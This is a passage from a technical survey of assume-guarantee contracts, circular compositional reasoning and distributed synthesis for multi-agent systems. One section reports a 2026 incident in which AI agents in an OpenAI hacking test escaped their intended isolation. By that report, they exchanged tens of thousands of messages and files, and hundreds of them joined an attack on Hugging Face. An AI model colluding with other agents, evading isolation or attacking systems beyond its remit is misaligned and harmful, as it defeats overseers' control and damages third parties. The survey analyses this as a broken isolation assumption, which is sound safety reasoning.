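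The seven pairs don't form a product set. Agent 1 may use 3 units when agent 2 uses none, but not when agent 2 uses 1. If agent 1 can't see agent 2's choice, it can meet its contract only by never using 3. This leaves six pairs, the same ones that fixed quotas of 2 and 1 allow, and no other quotas keep more. A contract may thus allow more choices than an agent with a limited local view can use.

The promise also has to match the assumption. If agent 2 promised only to use at most 2 units, it could keep its word and still break agent 1's assumption. Kanno and colleagues prove that, in any system whose global constraint consists of one requirement per agent, the contracts don't guarantee that constraint if a group's assumption about a neighbour excludes anything the neighbour's own requirement permits. The contracts do guarantee it if no assumption does this and there is no circle of breakable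 assumptions.

### Where assumptions come from

In all these examples, a person chose the promises. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them an art and leave automating it to future work. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, similarly found that success on large verification problems depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the system.

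Since 2003, researchers have also been able to learn the assumption for a given pair of components, using a method that *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes in full. The method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton, which is a diagram of states with the actions permitted in each. L* builds the automaton from answers to queries. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, provides those answers.

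Suppose components C₁ and C₂ both write to one file, and the global constraint φ is that they never write at the same time. C₂ always takes a lock before it writes. The algorithm has to find a promise A that C₁ keeps and that is enough for C₂:

1. L* proposes short sequences of actions by C₁, and the model checker determines for each whether φ could fail when C₂ runs alongside it. Writing without the lock could cause a violation. Taking the lock, writing and then releasing it could not.
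2. L* builds an automaton that fits the answers so far. This is the first guess at A.
3. The model checker tests ⟨A⟩ C₂ ⟨φ⟩. If the triple fails, A permits some harmful sequence, such as releasing the lock and then writing. L* revises A to exclude it, and the test starts again.
4. Once that triple holds, the model checker tests ⟨⊤⟩ C₁ ⟨A⟩. If this holds too, the sequential rule proves φ.
5. If it fails, C₁ can do something that A forbids. The model checker tries that sequence with C₂. If φ fails, the system has a real error. If not, A was too strict, and L* revises it to permit the sequence.

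The procedure always ends for components with finitely many states. Each new guess has more states than the one before, and none has more than the automaton for the weakest sufficient assumption, which permits everything C₁ could do without causing a violation. The procedure often stops before reaching that assumption, because a stricter one may be enough.

Learned assumptions can still become too large to handle. *Assume-guarantee reasoning with local specifications* (Lomuscio, Strulo and colleagues, 2012) attributes part of the problem to the global constraint. An assumption that has to secure the constraint for the whole system must describe even the parts that its component never interacts with. If the constraint consists of a separate requirement for each component, an assumption only needs to mention the variables that its component controls or reads.

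Smaller assumptions need more careful checking, though. When each assumption covers the whole system, it is enough to show that they can't all fail in the same run, because any one that holds guarantees the entire constraint. An assumption about one component's requirement guarantees only that requirement, so that check is no longer enough. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Lomuscio and colleagues, four components each have to settle on a constant value. Component 4 always outputs 1, so its assumption is empty and always holds, which means the assumptions never all fail together. Yet components 2 and 3 never settle, because at every step component 2 subtracts that 1 from its value and component 3 adds it.

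Their remedy is to check each assumption against the component's actual neighbours. This is sound, but it can reject a correct system if the neighbours satisfy the assumption only because a more distant component constrains them. In that case, the check has to include components two steps away, then three, until it succeeds or has covered everything that could influence the component being checked.

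### Does dividing a proof save work?

Jamieson Cobleigh, who helped develop the learning method, also helped test whether it is worth using. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of systems and requirements and tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and generated the assumptions automatically. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks, to see whether dividing the proof worked at sizes where checking the whole system failed.

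It could do so in only a few cases, and even then the largest system was only a few sizes bigger. Cobleigh and his co-authors called the results discouraging. Because they tried every two-way division, a poor choice of division can't explain the results. Their study leaves open whether dividing the system into three or more parts, or using assumptions written by people who know the system, would work better.

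Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005), however, reported significant savings when they combined learned assumptions with symbolic model checking, which handles large sets of states as formulas instead of listing them. The method of checking therefore seems to matter, as does the size of the assumption. If the assumption about C₁ needs nearly as many states as C₁ itself, checking C₂ with the assumption takes about as much work as checking the whole system, and finding the assumption takes more work still. The car platoon avoids this extra work because the promise that the car behind won't hit you is so simple.

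How agents are grouped can matter more than how many groups there are. Kanno and colleagues simulated twelve agents in a ring, each with a pump that feeds one of its own water tanks and one of the next agent's. Each agent had to keep its water levels within limits, and some had tighter limits than others. Agents in the same group planned together and treated the pumps of agents outside the group as an unknown disturbance. In the table, the safety margin is negative if a group couldn't guarantee that it would stay within its limits.

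| Grouping of the twelve agents | Longest computation for any group | Smallest safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve single agents | 0.34 s | −2.18 |
| Three groups of four | 5.28 s | −1.76 |
| Two groups of six | 27.28 s | 1.24 |
| All twelve together | 161.89 s | 2.83 |
| Four groups chosen to suit the limits | 5.44 s | 0.82 |

The last grouping sets its boundaries so that the agents exposed to outsiders have loose limits. It takes about a thirtieth of the joint plan's time but gives up most of the safety margin. Three equal groups take almost as long to compute but fail because one agent with tight limits is at a boundary.

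A proof that covers any number of machines usually needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step and implies the safety property. The statement tends to be long because every component's steps must preserve it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) instead look for a local invariant for each component, which only that component's steps must preserve and which can rely on that component's assumption. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

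Their first case is two-phase commit, which they divide into a coordinator, a network and the databases, linked by the sequential rule. The coordinator promises to send "commit" only after every database has reported it is ready, and never to send both "commit" and "abort". The network makes a matching promise about what it delivers, and the databases rely on this promise to ensure none of them makes a change that another abandons.

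A program called Endive found an invariant for the whole protocol in 35 seconds, and for the three components in 6, 15 and 30 seconds. Running the three component searches in parallel saves about 4 seconds, but running them one after another takes 52 seconds, about 50% longer than searching the whole protocol at once.

The second case, a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of data identical, gives better support for dividing the proof. Endive couldn't find an invariant for the whole protocol. After Dardik and Kang divided it into three components, Endive found an invariant for the smallest but not for the other two, so they wrote those by hand. The three local proofs have 372 steps in total, compared with 1,686 for a proof of the whole protocol that they also constructed by hand. They had to choose the components and the promises themselves, which the step count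 doesn't include.

The divided proof also shows which part of the protocol depends on which promise. For example, the component that elects leaders guarantees at most one leader per term of office, and the component that logs changes relies on this guarantee. An engineer could replace the election scheme and recheck only whether the new one keeps the same promises.

### When the assumption is false

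A contract guarantees nothing about behaviours outside its assumption. In the example with a cap of 3 units, if agent 2 breaks its promise and uses 3, agent 1 meets its contract whatever it does. It may therefore use 3 as well, for a total of 6. Fixed quotas are less fragile. If agent 1 has a quota of 2 and agent 2 a quota of 1, agent 1's limit still applies when agent 2 uses 3, so the total can't exceed 5. With quotas, the total exceeds the cap by at most the amount that agents use beyond their own limits.

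In a chain of contracts, one broken promise can undo all the later ones. If car 1 has faulty brakes and hits car 2, car 2's shield no longer guarantees that car 2 will stay clear of car 3. If cars 2 and 3 then crash, car 3 can't keep its promise to car 4 either. The proof that the platoon is safe is still correct, but it no longer applies to these cars.

Assumptions can fail on a larger scale. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

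Isolation is an assumption about an agent's surroundings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a single agent can't do serious damage without help. Written as a triple, this finding is ⟨no contact with other agents⟩ agent ⟨no serious damage⟩. It can be true without implying anything about agents that do have contact. Testing each of the 1,200 agents separately wouldn't help, because every test would rest on the same assumption and none would apply once the agents were in contact.

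A false assumption can also go unnoticed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anyone who relies on a promise therefore needs a way to check, while the system is running, whether the other side is keeping it. An agent's local view is often too narrow for this. Car 5 sees only the car ahead, so it wouldn't know that car 4 had broken its promise until the crash.

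## When may agents rely on each other's promises in a circle?

Suppose two agents each promise to send a signal eventually if the other does. If neither ever signals, both have kept their promises, because each promise applies only if the other agent signals. The two promises together therefore don't guarantee that either agent will signal.

The sequential rule avoids this by letting each component rely only on promises already established. A circular rule would drop that restriction and conclude from ⟨G₂⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩ that C₁ and C₂ together satisfy both G₁ and G₂. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a short counterexample in which both components are free to do anything and G₁ and G₂ are the same requirement. Both premises are trivially true, since each says only that the requirement holds whenever it holds, but nothing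 makes the requirement hold.

Safety promises can fail in the same way. Suppose two countries each promise never to test a weapon, provided the other never tests one. If both test on the same day, each has broken the other's condition, so neither has broken its promise.

### Keeping a promise one step longer

A slightly stronger promise solves the countries' problem. Each country promises not to test on any day unless the other has tested on an earlier day. On the first day there are no earlier days, so neither may test. If neither has tested up to day t, neither may test on day t + 1. By induction, neither ever tests.

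Under this promise, neither country may test until the day after the other has. If country 2 first tests on Tuesday, country 1 may test on Wednesday at the earliest. In symbols, q ▷ p means that p holds at each step if q held at all earlier steps. If C₁ satisfies q ▷ p and C₂ satisfies p ▷ q, then p and q both hold at every step.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport built a general rule on this idea in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). The safety part of a requirement is the strongest safety property that follows from it. Under the rule, a component must keep the safety part of its guarantee for one step beyond the point where its assumption fails, and the assumptions must follow from the safety parts of the other requirements.

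The rule therefore never lets a component rely on another's liveness promise, even in one direction. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) illustrates this limit with two programs that each control a flag. Program 2 raises its flag again and again, and lowers it only when program 1's flag is up. Program 1 repeatedly sets its own flag to match program 2's. Both flags therefore go up infinitely often, but the rule can't prove it. No finite run violates "infinitely often", so this requirement has no useful safety part for program 1 to assume. Without an assumption about program 2, program 1's flag might stay down forever.

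The two silent agents show why Abadi and Lamport were so strict. On any day, each agent can truthfully say that it hasn't broken its promise yet, so the induction proves only that neither has broken a promise so far. That remains true even if both stay silent for ever.

### Liveness promises with a date attached

A circle of liveness promises can still work if each promise concerns something that starts at a definite time. For example, we can split the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer into one promise for each step t, which is that a request arriving at step t eventually gets an answer, however late. To keep its promise for step t, an agent may then assume that the other agent keeps its own promise for all requests that arrived by step t − 1.

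McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), used this approach to check a processor that runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, not in the order of the program. It had to satisfy two liveness properties:

- The inputs that an instruction needs eventually arrive.
- Every instruction eventually produces its result.

Each depends on the other, because one instruction's input is another's result. But an instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that uses it. So to prove that inputs arrive for an instruction entering at step t, we only need to assume that instructions that entered by step t − 1 produce their results. To prove that the instruction produces its own result, we can assume that its inputs arrive, with no one-step delay.

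In general, McMillan draws an arrow from each property to every property whose proof uses it, and marks the arrow as delayed if the proof at step t uses the first property only up to step t − 1. With finitely many properties, the reasoning is sound if every circle of arrows contains at least one delayed arrow. The other arrows then order the properties, with each one above those it relies on at the same step. This order is well-founded, meaning that no descending sequence of properties goes on forever.

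Namjoshi and Trefler give a short proof. Suppose some property fails, and let k be the first step at which any property fails. Among the properties that fail at step k, choose one that is lowest in the order. Everything it relies on at step k is lower, so it holds. Everything it relies on at earlier steps also holds, because no property fails before step k. The chosen property must then hold at step k, which is a contradiction. Rushby (2001) used the theorem prover PVS to verify the rule's soundness in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*.

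For the processor, the method reduced verification to five small model-checking problems, each with at most 20 state variables. The whole check took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor and covered designs with any number of registers and execution units. The check also needed fairness assumptions about the arbiters, the circuits that select which instruction goes next, because an arbiter could otherwise pass over the same instruction forever.

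The rule doesn't certify the two silent agents. At the first step, neither agent has an earlier promise to rely on, so at least one would have to signal without waiting for the other.

### Which circles are unsound?

Keeping a guarantee one step longer is an extra demand on whoever builds the agents. Kanno and colleagues note that engineers have systematic ways to build such controllers only for restricted classes of requirements, and therefore ask when ordinary contracts, without the extra step, are enough.

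In their setting, agent j has a set Mⱼ of behaviours it is capable of, and its own requirement permits a subset Sⱼ of them. A behaviour here covers the whole run. The global constraint is that every agent meets its requirement. The agents form groups, which can also consist of one agent. Each group assumes that a neighbouring agent j outside it stays within some set Wⱼ, and guarantees that its own members meet their requirements. Draw an arrow from group D to group C if a member of D is capable of breaking an assumption that C makes. The contracts guarantee the global constraint exactly when two conditions hold:

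- An agent that meets its own requirement never breaks an assumption about it, so Sⱼ ⊆ Wⱼ for every assumption.
- The arrows form no circle.

To see that the conditions are sufficient, suppose every group keeps its contract but some group C's assumption is broken. A member of a neighbouring group D must have broken it, and by the first condition that member also violated its own requirement. Since D kept its contract, D's assumption must have been broken too. The same argument leads from D back to another group, and so on. Because there are finitely many groups, the path eventually returns to one it has already visited, so the arrows form a circle. If there is no circle, all the assumptions hold, and so do all the guarantees.

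The conditions are also necessary. If the first one fails, an agent can meet its requirement and still break group C's assumption. C's contract then no longer restricts C. Since each requirement rules out at least one behaviour, a member of C can violate its requirement while every group keeps its contract. If the arrows form a circle, one agent in each group on the circle can break the next group's assumption. Every contract on the circle then stops applying, as with the two countries that test on the same day.

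This is consistent with the proof by induction. The theorem is about whether the global constraint holds for all agents that meet the contracts. Two countries that test on the same day meet the original contracts but break the stronger promise, which forbids this. The induction proof covers fewer agents, so it can allow more circles.

Merging agents into groups can create a circle. Suppose twelve agents form a ring in which agent 1 makes a breakable assumption about agent 12, and agent 7 makes one about agent 6. If every agent is its own group, these two assumptions don't form a circle. But if agents 1 to 6 form one group and agents 7 to 12 another, each group relies on the other, and the contracts no longer guarantee anything. Kanno and colleagues prove that every grouping is safe if only one agent makes breakable assumptions, or if all such assumptions are about the same agent. In a one-way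 ring, no weaker condition is enough.

The water-tank simulation by Kanno and colleagues followed this rule. Agent 12 could change its pump's voltage by up to 1.5 volts either way, but agent 1 assumed a change of at most 1 volt. Planning alone, agent 1 could keep its water levels within limits only with this assumption. No other agent made an assumption that another agent could break, so the researchers could try different groupings without checking each one for circles.

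However, the other agents then have to plan for anything an outside neighbour can do, which is why most of the twelve agents couldn't guarantee their limits when each planned alone. Planning for all twelve together removes this uncertainty but increases the planning problem from 127 yes-or-no variables to 1,524.

### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues let every agent rely on all the others. This is sound because a program checks the whole set of obligations together before the agents start.

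Suppose trains A and B wait at opposite ends of a single track with four sections. Each minute, a waiting train can enter or keep waiting. A train on the track can't stop, so it moves forward one section. Each train has an obligation never to collide. The program works as follows:

1. It turns each obligation into a monitor, an automaton that enters a bad state as soon as the obligation is broken beyond repair. It then lists every situation, meaning a state of the trains together with a state of each monitor.
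2. It deletes every situation in which a monitor is in a bad state. Here, these are the collisions.
3. For each remaining situation, it looks for non-empty lists of actions, one for each agent, such that every combination of choices leads to a situation not yet deleted, whatever happens by chance. If no such lists exist, it deletes the situation. This removes the case where the trains face each other in the two middle sections, because their next move is a collision.
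4. It repeats step 3 until there is nothing more to delete. The next round removes the case where both trains have just entered, and then the process stops.

The remaining situations form a greatest fixed point, the largest set that another round of step 3 would leave unchanged. The process always ends because there are finitely many situations.

When both trains are waiting, their lists can't both contain "enter". One train may enter or wait, and the other may only wait. Allowing either train to enter keeps the same number of actions, so the program uses a fixed order to choose between them. If A comes first, B waits until A comes out at B's end of the track. B can see A come out, so the trains don't need to communicate.

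The obligations are certified if they imply the global constraint and the starting situation survives the deletions. Safety then follows by induction, because the agents start in a surviving situation and every combination of permitted actions leads to another surviving situation. No monitor therefore ever enters a bad state.

Because this method fixes what each agent may do at every step, it accepts circles that the acyclicity theorem rejects. But it covers only safety obligations, so if A never enters, B waits for ever and neither train breaks its obligation. The program also has to examine the states of all the agents together, so the work of finding the lists isn't divided, even though the agents later act separately.

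Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. The last column of the table shows where cautious filters would have worked. These filters allow only actions that are safe whatever the other agents do.

| Task | Agents | Sets of obligations examined | Sets certified | Could cautious filters enforce the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding doors open for a runner | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
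| Warehouse robots giving way | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Laying routes across a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Trains avoiding deadlock | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Loading food together | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Cars in a platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |

The agents learned by trial and error, while the program switched between certified sets of obligations to find the set that brought the team the most reward. It switched only between episodes, so the safety proof applied throughout training. The proof holds only if the finite model used for the check matches the task in every respect relevant to the obligations.

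Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods. Two used contracts, and the rest had ordinary shields, penalized violations, or had no shield. In the tasks where cautious filters worked, agents with contracts got more reward than agents with those filters. Their reward approached that of a shielded team under central control. Choosing among contracts added little training time, not counting the time needed to certify them beforehand. But the tasks were small, and each setting had only three training runs. The platoon had two controlled cars and a leader, whereas Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars by giving the promises a fixed order.

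The experiments also don't show how much the circles contributed. In the door task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the two agents might step off their plates, a cautious filter has to keep the runner away from the doors. Once they promise to stay, the runner can go through. But they can keep that promise whatever the runner does, so a sequence of promises would also work, without a circle. None of the 15 methods used such a sequence, so the gain might come from having promises at all rather than from making them circular.

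### Why no circular rule covers every case

A rule for circular reasoning needs a side condition that separates the safe circles from the unsafe ones. Maier proves that no such rule can be sound, complete and compositional at once. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its premises and side condition are. It is complete if its side condition holds whenever its premises and conclusion are true. It is compositional if each premise, and each test in the side condition, involves at most one component along with the properties in question, though the side condition may combine the results of several tests.

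Suppose a safe must stay shut. It opens only if two officers turn their keys in the same minute, and each key works in only one minute of the day. Each officer promises that the safe will stay shut if the other officer keeps it shut, which is trivially true. But the safe can open if both keys work in the same minute, and it stays shut otherwise. The side condition must therefore determine whether the two minutes are the same.

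Suppose the rule applies three yes-or-no tests to each officer. Three tests can give only eight sets of answers, so among any nine possible minutes, at least two give the same answers for the first officer. Say these are minutes 4 and 7. A complete rule must accept the pair in which the first officer's key works in minute 4 and the second's in minute 7, because that pair is safe. But the tests give the same answers when both keys work in minute 7, so the rule accepts that pair too, and the safe can open.

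More tests only raise the number of minutes the argument needs. The theorem therefore requires an unlimited supply of components that behave like these officers, any two of which allow only the required behaviour when they run together. Maier shows that this supply exists whenever components are sets of traces built from at least two events, as they are in nearly every system of interest. The theorem doesn't apply to the sequential rule, which is sound without a side condition.

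It is also consistent with the exact condition that Kanno and colleagues found, because they ask whether contracts work for every possible set of agents that meets them. The officers' promises fail that test, although two particular officers may be safe together.

### What an extra fact can do

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000), published three years before Maier's result, gives a circular rule that is sound and, in a different sense, complete. The rule lets the person writing the proof add facts about the components that the requirement doesn't mention.

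Such facts are needed in an example where two programs juggle four tokens, one in each hand. At every step, each program's left hand catches what the other's right hand throws, and its right hand catches what its own left hand throws. All four hands start full, so they stay full. McMillan's rule can't prove that both left hands are always full from that requirement alone, because each left hand depends on the other program's right hand, which isn't part of the requirement. If we add that the right hands are always full too, the induction works.

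In general, let g₁ and g₂ be the requirements for the two programs, and let h₁ and h₂ be the added facts. The first program has to satisfy

(h₂ ∧ g₂) ▷ ((h₂ ⇒ g₁) ∧ h₁),

and the second has to satisfy the same formula with the numbers swapped. In words, if h₂ and g₂ have held at all earlier steps, then h₁ must hold now, and g₁ must hold now if h₂ does. For the juggling programs, the g's say that the left hands are full and the h's say the same of the right hands.

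Namjoshi and Trefler prove that suitable facts exist whenever the two programs together meet the requirement. If any assumption about the outside world concerns only variables that both programs share, the added facts need to mention only those variables. In the worst case, however, a fact has to describe everything a program can do through the shared variables, and that description may be no simpler than the program itself.

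Maier's theorem allows this because the rule is complete only if someone supplies the right facts. For the officers, one added fact is enough: the first officer's key works only in minute 4. We can check this by looking at the first officer alone, then check that the second officer's key doesn't work in minute 4. Maier points out that the components become simpler to check, but a proof becomes harder to find.

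Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn any proof by their circular rule into a sequential one, and vice versa. In the example of the two countries, country 1 can promise not to test unless country 2 has tested on an earlier day. It can keep this promise whatever country 2 does, so the promise as a whole needs no assumption and can come first in a sequence. Country 2 can then rely on it, and country 2's own promise completes the proof that neither country ever tests.

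## Can the local obligations be computed from the global requirement?

If the agents are programs with finitely many states, a model checker can always determine whether a proposed split works, though this may take a long time. Finding a split is harder, because an agent's obligation can depend on everything it has observed so far, and that history can grow without limit. There are therefore infinitely many candidates, and rejecting any finite number of them doesn't show that the rest fail.

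The methods described so far mostly avoid this search. In many of them, a person writes the promises. The L*-based learning method finds an assumption only for components that already exist, and Adalat and colleagues certify obligations from a finite list of candidates. It would be more convenient to give a program the global requirement and get back an obligation for each agent.

### Projecting a task onto what each agent sees

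The most direct approach is to give each agent the part of the requirement that it can see. If the requirement is a set of permitted sequences of events, projection produces each agent's part by deleting the events that the agent neither performs nor observes. An event is private if only one agent performs or observes it, and shared otherwise.

Running the agents side by side recombines the parts. Each agent can perform a private event whenever its own part permits it. Agents perform a shared event together, and only when every agent that shares it is ready.

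Suppose exactly one of two events, a and b, must happen, where a is private to agent 1 and b to agent 2. Agent 1 does a in one permitted run and nothing in the other, so its part is "a or nothing". Agent 2's part is "b or nothing". Together, these parts permit a alone and b alone, but they also allow both events to happen, or neither.

The recombined task always contains every permitted run but may also contain forbidden ones, as with the generous lists for two agents and one forbidden pair.

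If the projections together permit forbidden runs, no other pair of parts can match the requirement exactly. Any parts that covered every permitted run would have to contain the projections, so they would permit the same forbidden runs. There may still be a sound split that excludes some permitted runs. In the example, agent 1 can promise always to do a, and agent 2 can promise never to do b.

### Four conditions for two agents

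Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, work out when projection loses nothing. They describe the task as an automaton in which each event has at most one outcome. Their automata don't mark when a task is complete, so a run in which nothing has happened yet always counts as permitted. For two agents, the projected parts recombine into the original task exactly when four conditions hold:

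- If a private event of agent 1 and a private event of agent 2 are both possible next, the task must permit both of them, in either order.
- If the task permits two such events in one order, it must permit the other order too, and the same events must be able to follow.
- If two permitted sequences have the same first shared event, the task must also permit agent 1's part of one combined with agent 2's part of the other.
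- If an event can lead an agent to two situations in its projected part, both must permit the same continuations. Otherwise, the agent could end up in the wrong one and get stuck.

Suppose a task requires agent 1 to prime a wall before agent 2 paints it, and both events are private. Agent 1's part is "prime" and agent 2's is "paint", so nothing stops agent 2 from painting first. The task fails the second condition because it permits only one order. Adding a shared event, such as a handover, solves the problem. Agent 1 primes and then hands over, while agent 2 waits for the handover before painting. The only complete run is now the correct one, but the agents have to communicate each time they do the task.

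The third condition applies the mixing test to sequences. Suppose a task allows two inspectors either to both file reports before a joint meeting, or to meet first and have only inspector 2 file afterwards. If each inspector follows only their own projected part, inspector 1 can also file before the meeting and inspector 2 after it, which the task doesn't allow.

The first three conditions are enough for a sound split. The fourth ensures that the team can still do everything the task permits.

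In Karimadini and Lin's main example, three robots respond to a fire. Robot 2 enters the burning room through a one-way door and can return only through a heavy door that robots 1 and 3 must open together. The method first separates robot 2's task from the joint task of the other two, then divides the joint task. Robot 2 shares three events with the others: the heavy door has opened, robot 2 has returned, and the team resets. Robots 1 and 3 share these and three more, for pushing the door, moving back and closing it. The robots must stay within communication range throughout to synchronise on these events.

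If the two-agent conditions fail, projection cannot split the task without loss under the given division of events, though sharing another event may make a lossless split possible. For larger teams, separating one agent at a time is less conclusive, because it may fail on a task that can be divided. *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for any finite number of agents.

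### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Projection tries only one candidate. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether suitable programs for the agents exist. Finding such programs is called distributed synthesis. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), the simplest undecidable arrangement has two agents. Each receives its own input from the environment, has no access to the other's input, and produces its own output. The requirement, written in temporal logic, covers all the inputs and outputs together.

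The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it eventually stops. Pnueli and Rosner turn any such program into a requirement that two agents can meet exactly if the program stops:

1. Whenever an agent receives a prompt, it must write out the next snapshot of the program's memory, one symbol at a time.
2. If both agents have received the same number of prompts and write at the same time, their snapshots must be identical.
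3. If one agent is a single prompt ahead, its snapshot must show the program one step later than the other's.
4. The snapshots must eventually show that the program has stopped.

Neither agent knows how many prompts the other has received, so neither can tell which comparison its snapshot must pass. The only safe plan is for both to write out the program's true history. If the program never stops, that history can't meet the fourth demand. An algorithm that could decide whether suitable agents exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

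A single agent that saw both sets of prompts would know which comparison was coming and could make up snapshots to pass it. The proof therefore depends on neither agent seeing the other's prompts. The problem is decidable for a single agent that sees everything.

### Which arrangements remain decidable?

In 2005, Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe showed that the problem is decidable exactly for arrangements without an information fork, as summarised in *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017). An arrangement contains an information fork if two agents each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. For example, two guards who each watch a different door form a fork, but not if one of them can see both doors.

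A pipeline has no fork. The first agent observes the environment and sends messages to the second, which sends messages to the third, and so on. Each agent knows at least as much as those after it, so it can predict what they will do once their programs are fixed. With a fork, some requirements are still easy to split, but no algorithm works for all of them. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) concludes that guaranteeing an answer requires restricting the requirements or keeping essentially to pipelines.

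*Symmetric Synthesis* proves that requiring all the agents to run the same program can make the problem undecidable even without a fork, so designers of identical robots can't rely on the fork criterion.

Letting agents share more of what they know makes the problem decidable for more arrangements. In the model of *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012), two agents that synchronise also exchange everything they have learned. Under some restrictions, the problem is decidable for a server with several clients, even though each client interacts with the environment separately. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) extends this to all tree-shaped hierarchies, provided that each requirement concerns a single agent. The computing time is exponential for a server whose clients don't communicate with one another, and each further level of the hierarchy adds another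 exponential. Hugo Gimbert proved in 2022 that the problem is undecidable in this model if the arrangement can have any shape.

### The same limits in control engineering

In supervisory control, a system such as a factory produces events, and each supervisor can observe only some of them and block only some of them. In 1992, Karen Rudie and Murray Wonham asked under what conditions several supervisors can together enforce exactly a given set of permitted runs.

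The main condition is co-observability, which requires that whenever an event must not happen next, at least one supervisor that can block it has seen enough to know this. Suppose a valve must stay closed when a tank is full. If only supervisor 1 can block the valve and only supervisor 2 sees the tank, supervisor 1 can't tell when to act, so the condition fails. The supervisors could still keep the system safe by blocking the valve permanently, but that would also forbid runs the designer wanted to permit.

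For finite automata and a fixed number of supervisors, a program can check co-observability in polynomial time. If co-observability fails, no supervisors with these views can enforce exactly the given set of runs, though they may still be able to enforce a smaller set.

Stavros Tripakis showed in the early 2000s that such questions can be undecidable. Suppose two observers each log the events they see, without recording the times. After the run, a judge receives both complete logs and must decide whether the run was permitted. The judge can do this exactly when no permitted run produces the same pair of logs as a forbidden one. With one observer, an algorithm can check this condition by comparing the logs from permitted and forbidden runs, but Tripakis proved that with two, no algorithm can check it in every case, even when finite automata describe all the runs. He used this result to show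 that a problem of decentralised control is also undecidable.

### Limiting the search or the requirement

One way around these results is to limit the size of the agents' programs. Bounded synthesis looks for programs with, say, two memory states each, then three, then four. The search at each size always ends because there are finitely many programs of that size. But an agent with one yes-or-no input, one yes-or-no output and four memory states has 1,048,576 possible programs, and two such agents have about 1.1 trillion possible pairs of programs. The method therefore turns the problem into a set of constraints and gives it to a solver, instead of trying the combinations one by one.

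If the solver finds nothing, there is no solution within the size limit, but a larger one may exist. If the designer keeps raising the limit, the method eventually finds a finite-memory solution if one exists, and otherwise runs forever. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (2015) recommends the same approach for a logic that can require events to happen within some time limit that the designer doesn't have to specify. Adding such time limits doesn't change which arrangements are decidable, because the information-fork criterion still applies.

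Another option is to restrict what the requirement can refer to. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) considers two agents whose connection can change, and allows requirements about the links between them but not about the content of their messages. The snapshot argument then fails, because it depends on comparing what the agents write.

The problem becomes decidable for the kinds of links considered there, and a negative answer means no suitable agents exist. But the time bound in the proof is quadruply exponential. A number of the form 2^(2^(2^(2ⁿ))) is 65,536 when n is 1 and has 19,729 digits when n is 2.

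### When a person supplies the contract

A designer who already has an idea of how the agents should cooperate can write it down and let a program check it. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) does this for requirements that agents can meet to different degrees. Its logic gives each run a score between 0 and 1, and the system must achieve the best score that the environment's behavior allows.

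In their example, two trucks deliver goods to a building site and a third vehicle provides a video feed. After each call from the site, the video vehicle and at least one truck must arrive within two time steps. This shared task counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth. A truck must repeatedly spend two consecutive steps at its base, and it loses half its own score if it ever travels in bad weather.

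If there are calls and bad weather at every step, the best possible total is 5/6. The trucks can reach it by taking turns, in which case both travel in bad weather and each loses half of its sixth. Alternatively, one truck can answer every call and lose its whole sixth, because it never gets two steps at its base. The trucks have to choose the same plan, because if each leaves the calls to the other, neither delivers the goods.

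The contract therefore lists, for each achievable total, the combinations of individual scores the agents may aim for. It also includes an assume-guarantee contract for every agent at each total. If the other agents make these combinations impossible, the agent only has to get the best score it can on its own requirements.

Dewes and Dimitrova prove that agents that meet such a contract also meet the global requirement. They also prove that every system that meets the requirement meets some contract of this kind. But the contract in the second proof consists of each agent's program written out, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short or useful one exists.

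For each agent, a program checks the contract by building an automaton that accepts every run in which the agent breaks its part, then searching for such a run among those the agent can produce. Dewes and Dimitrova compared this with checking the whole system at once, using a prototype with a 30-minute time limit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

| Test case | Agents | Check using the contract | Check of the whole system | Recheck after changing one agent |
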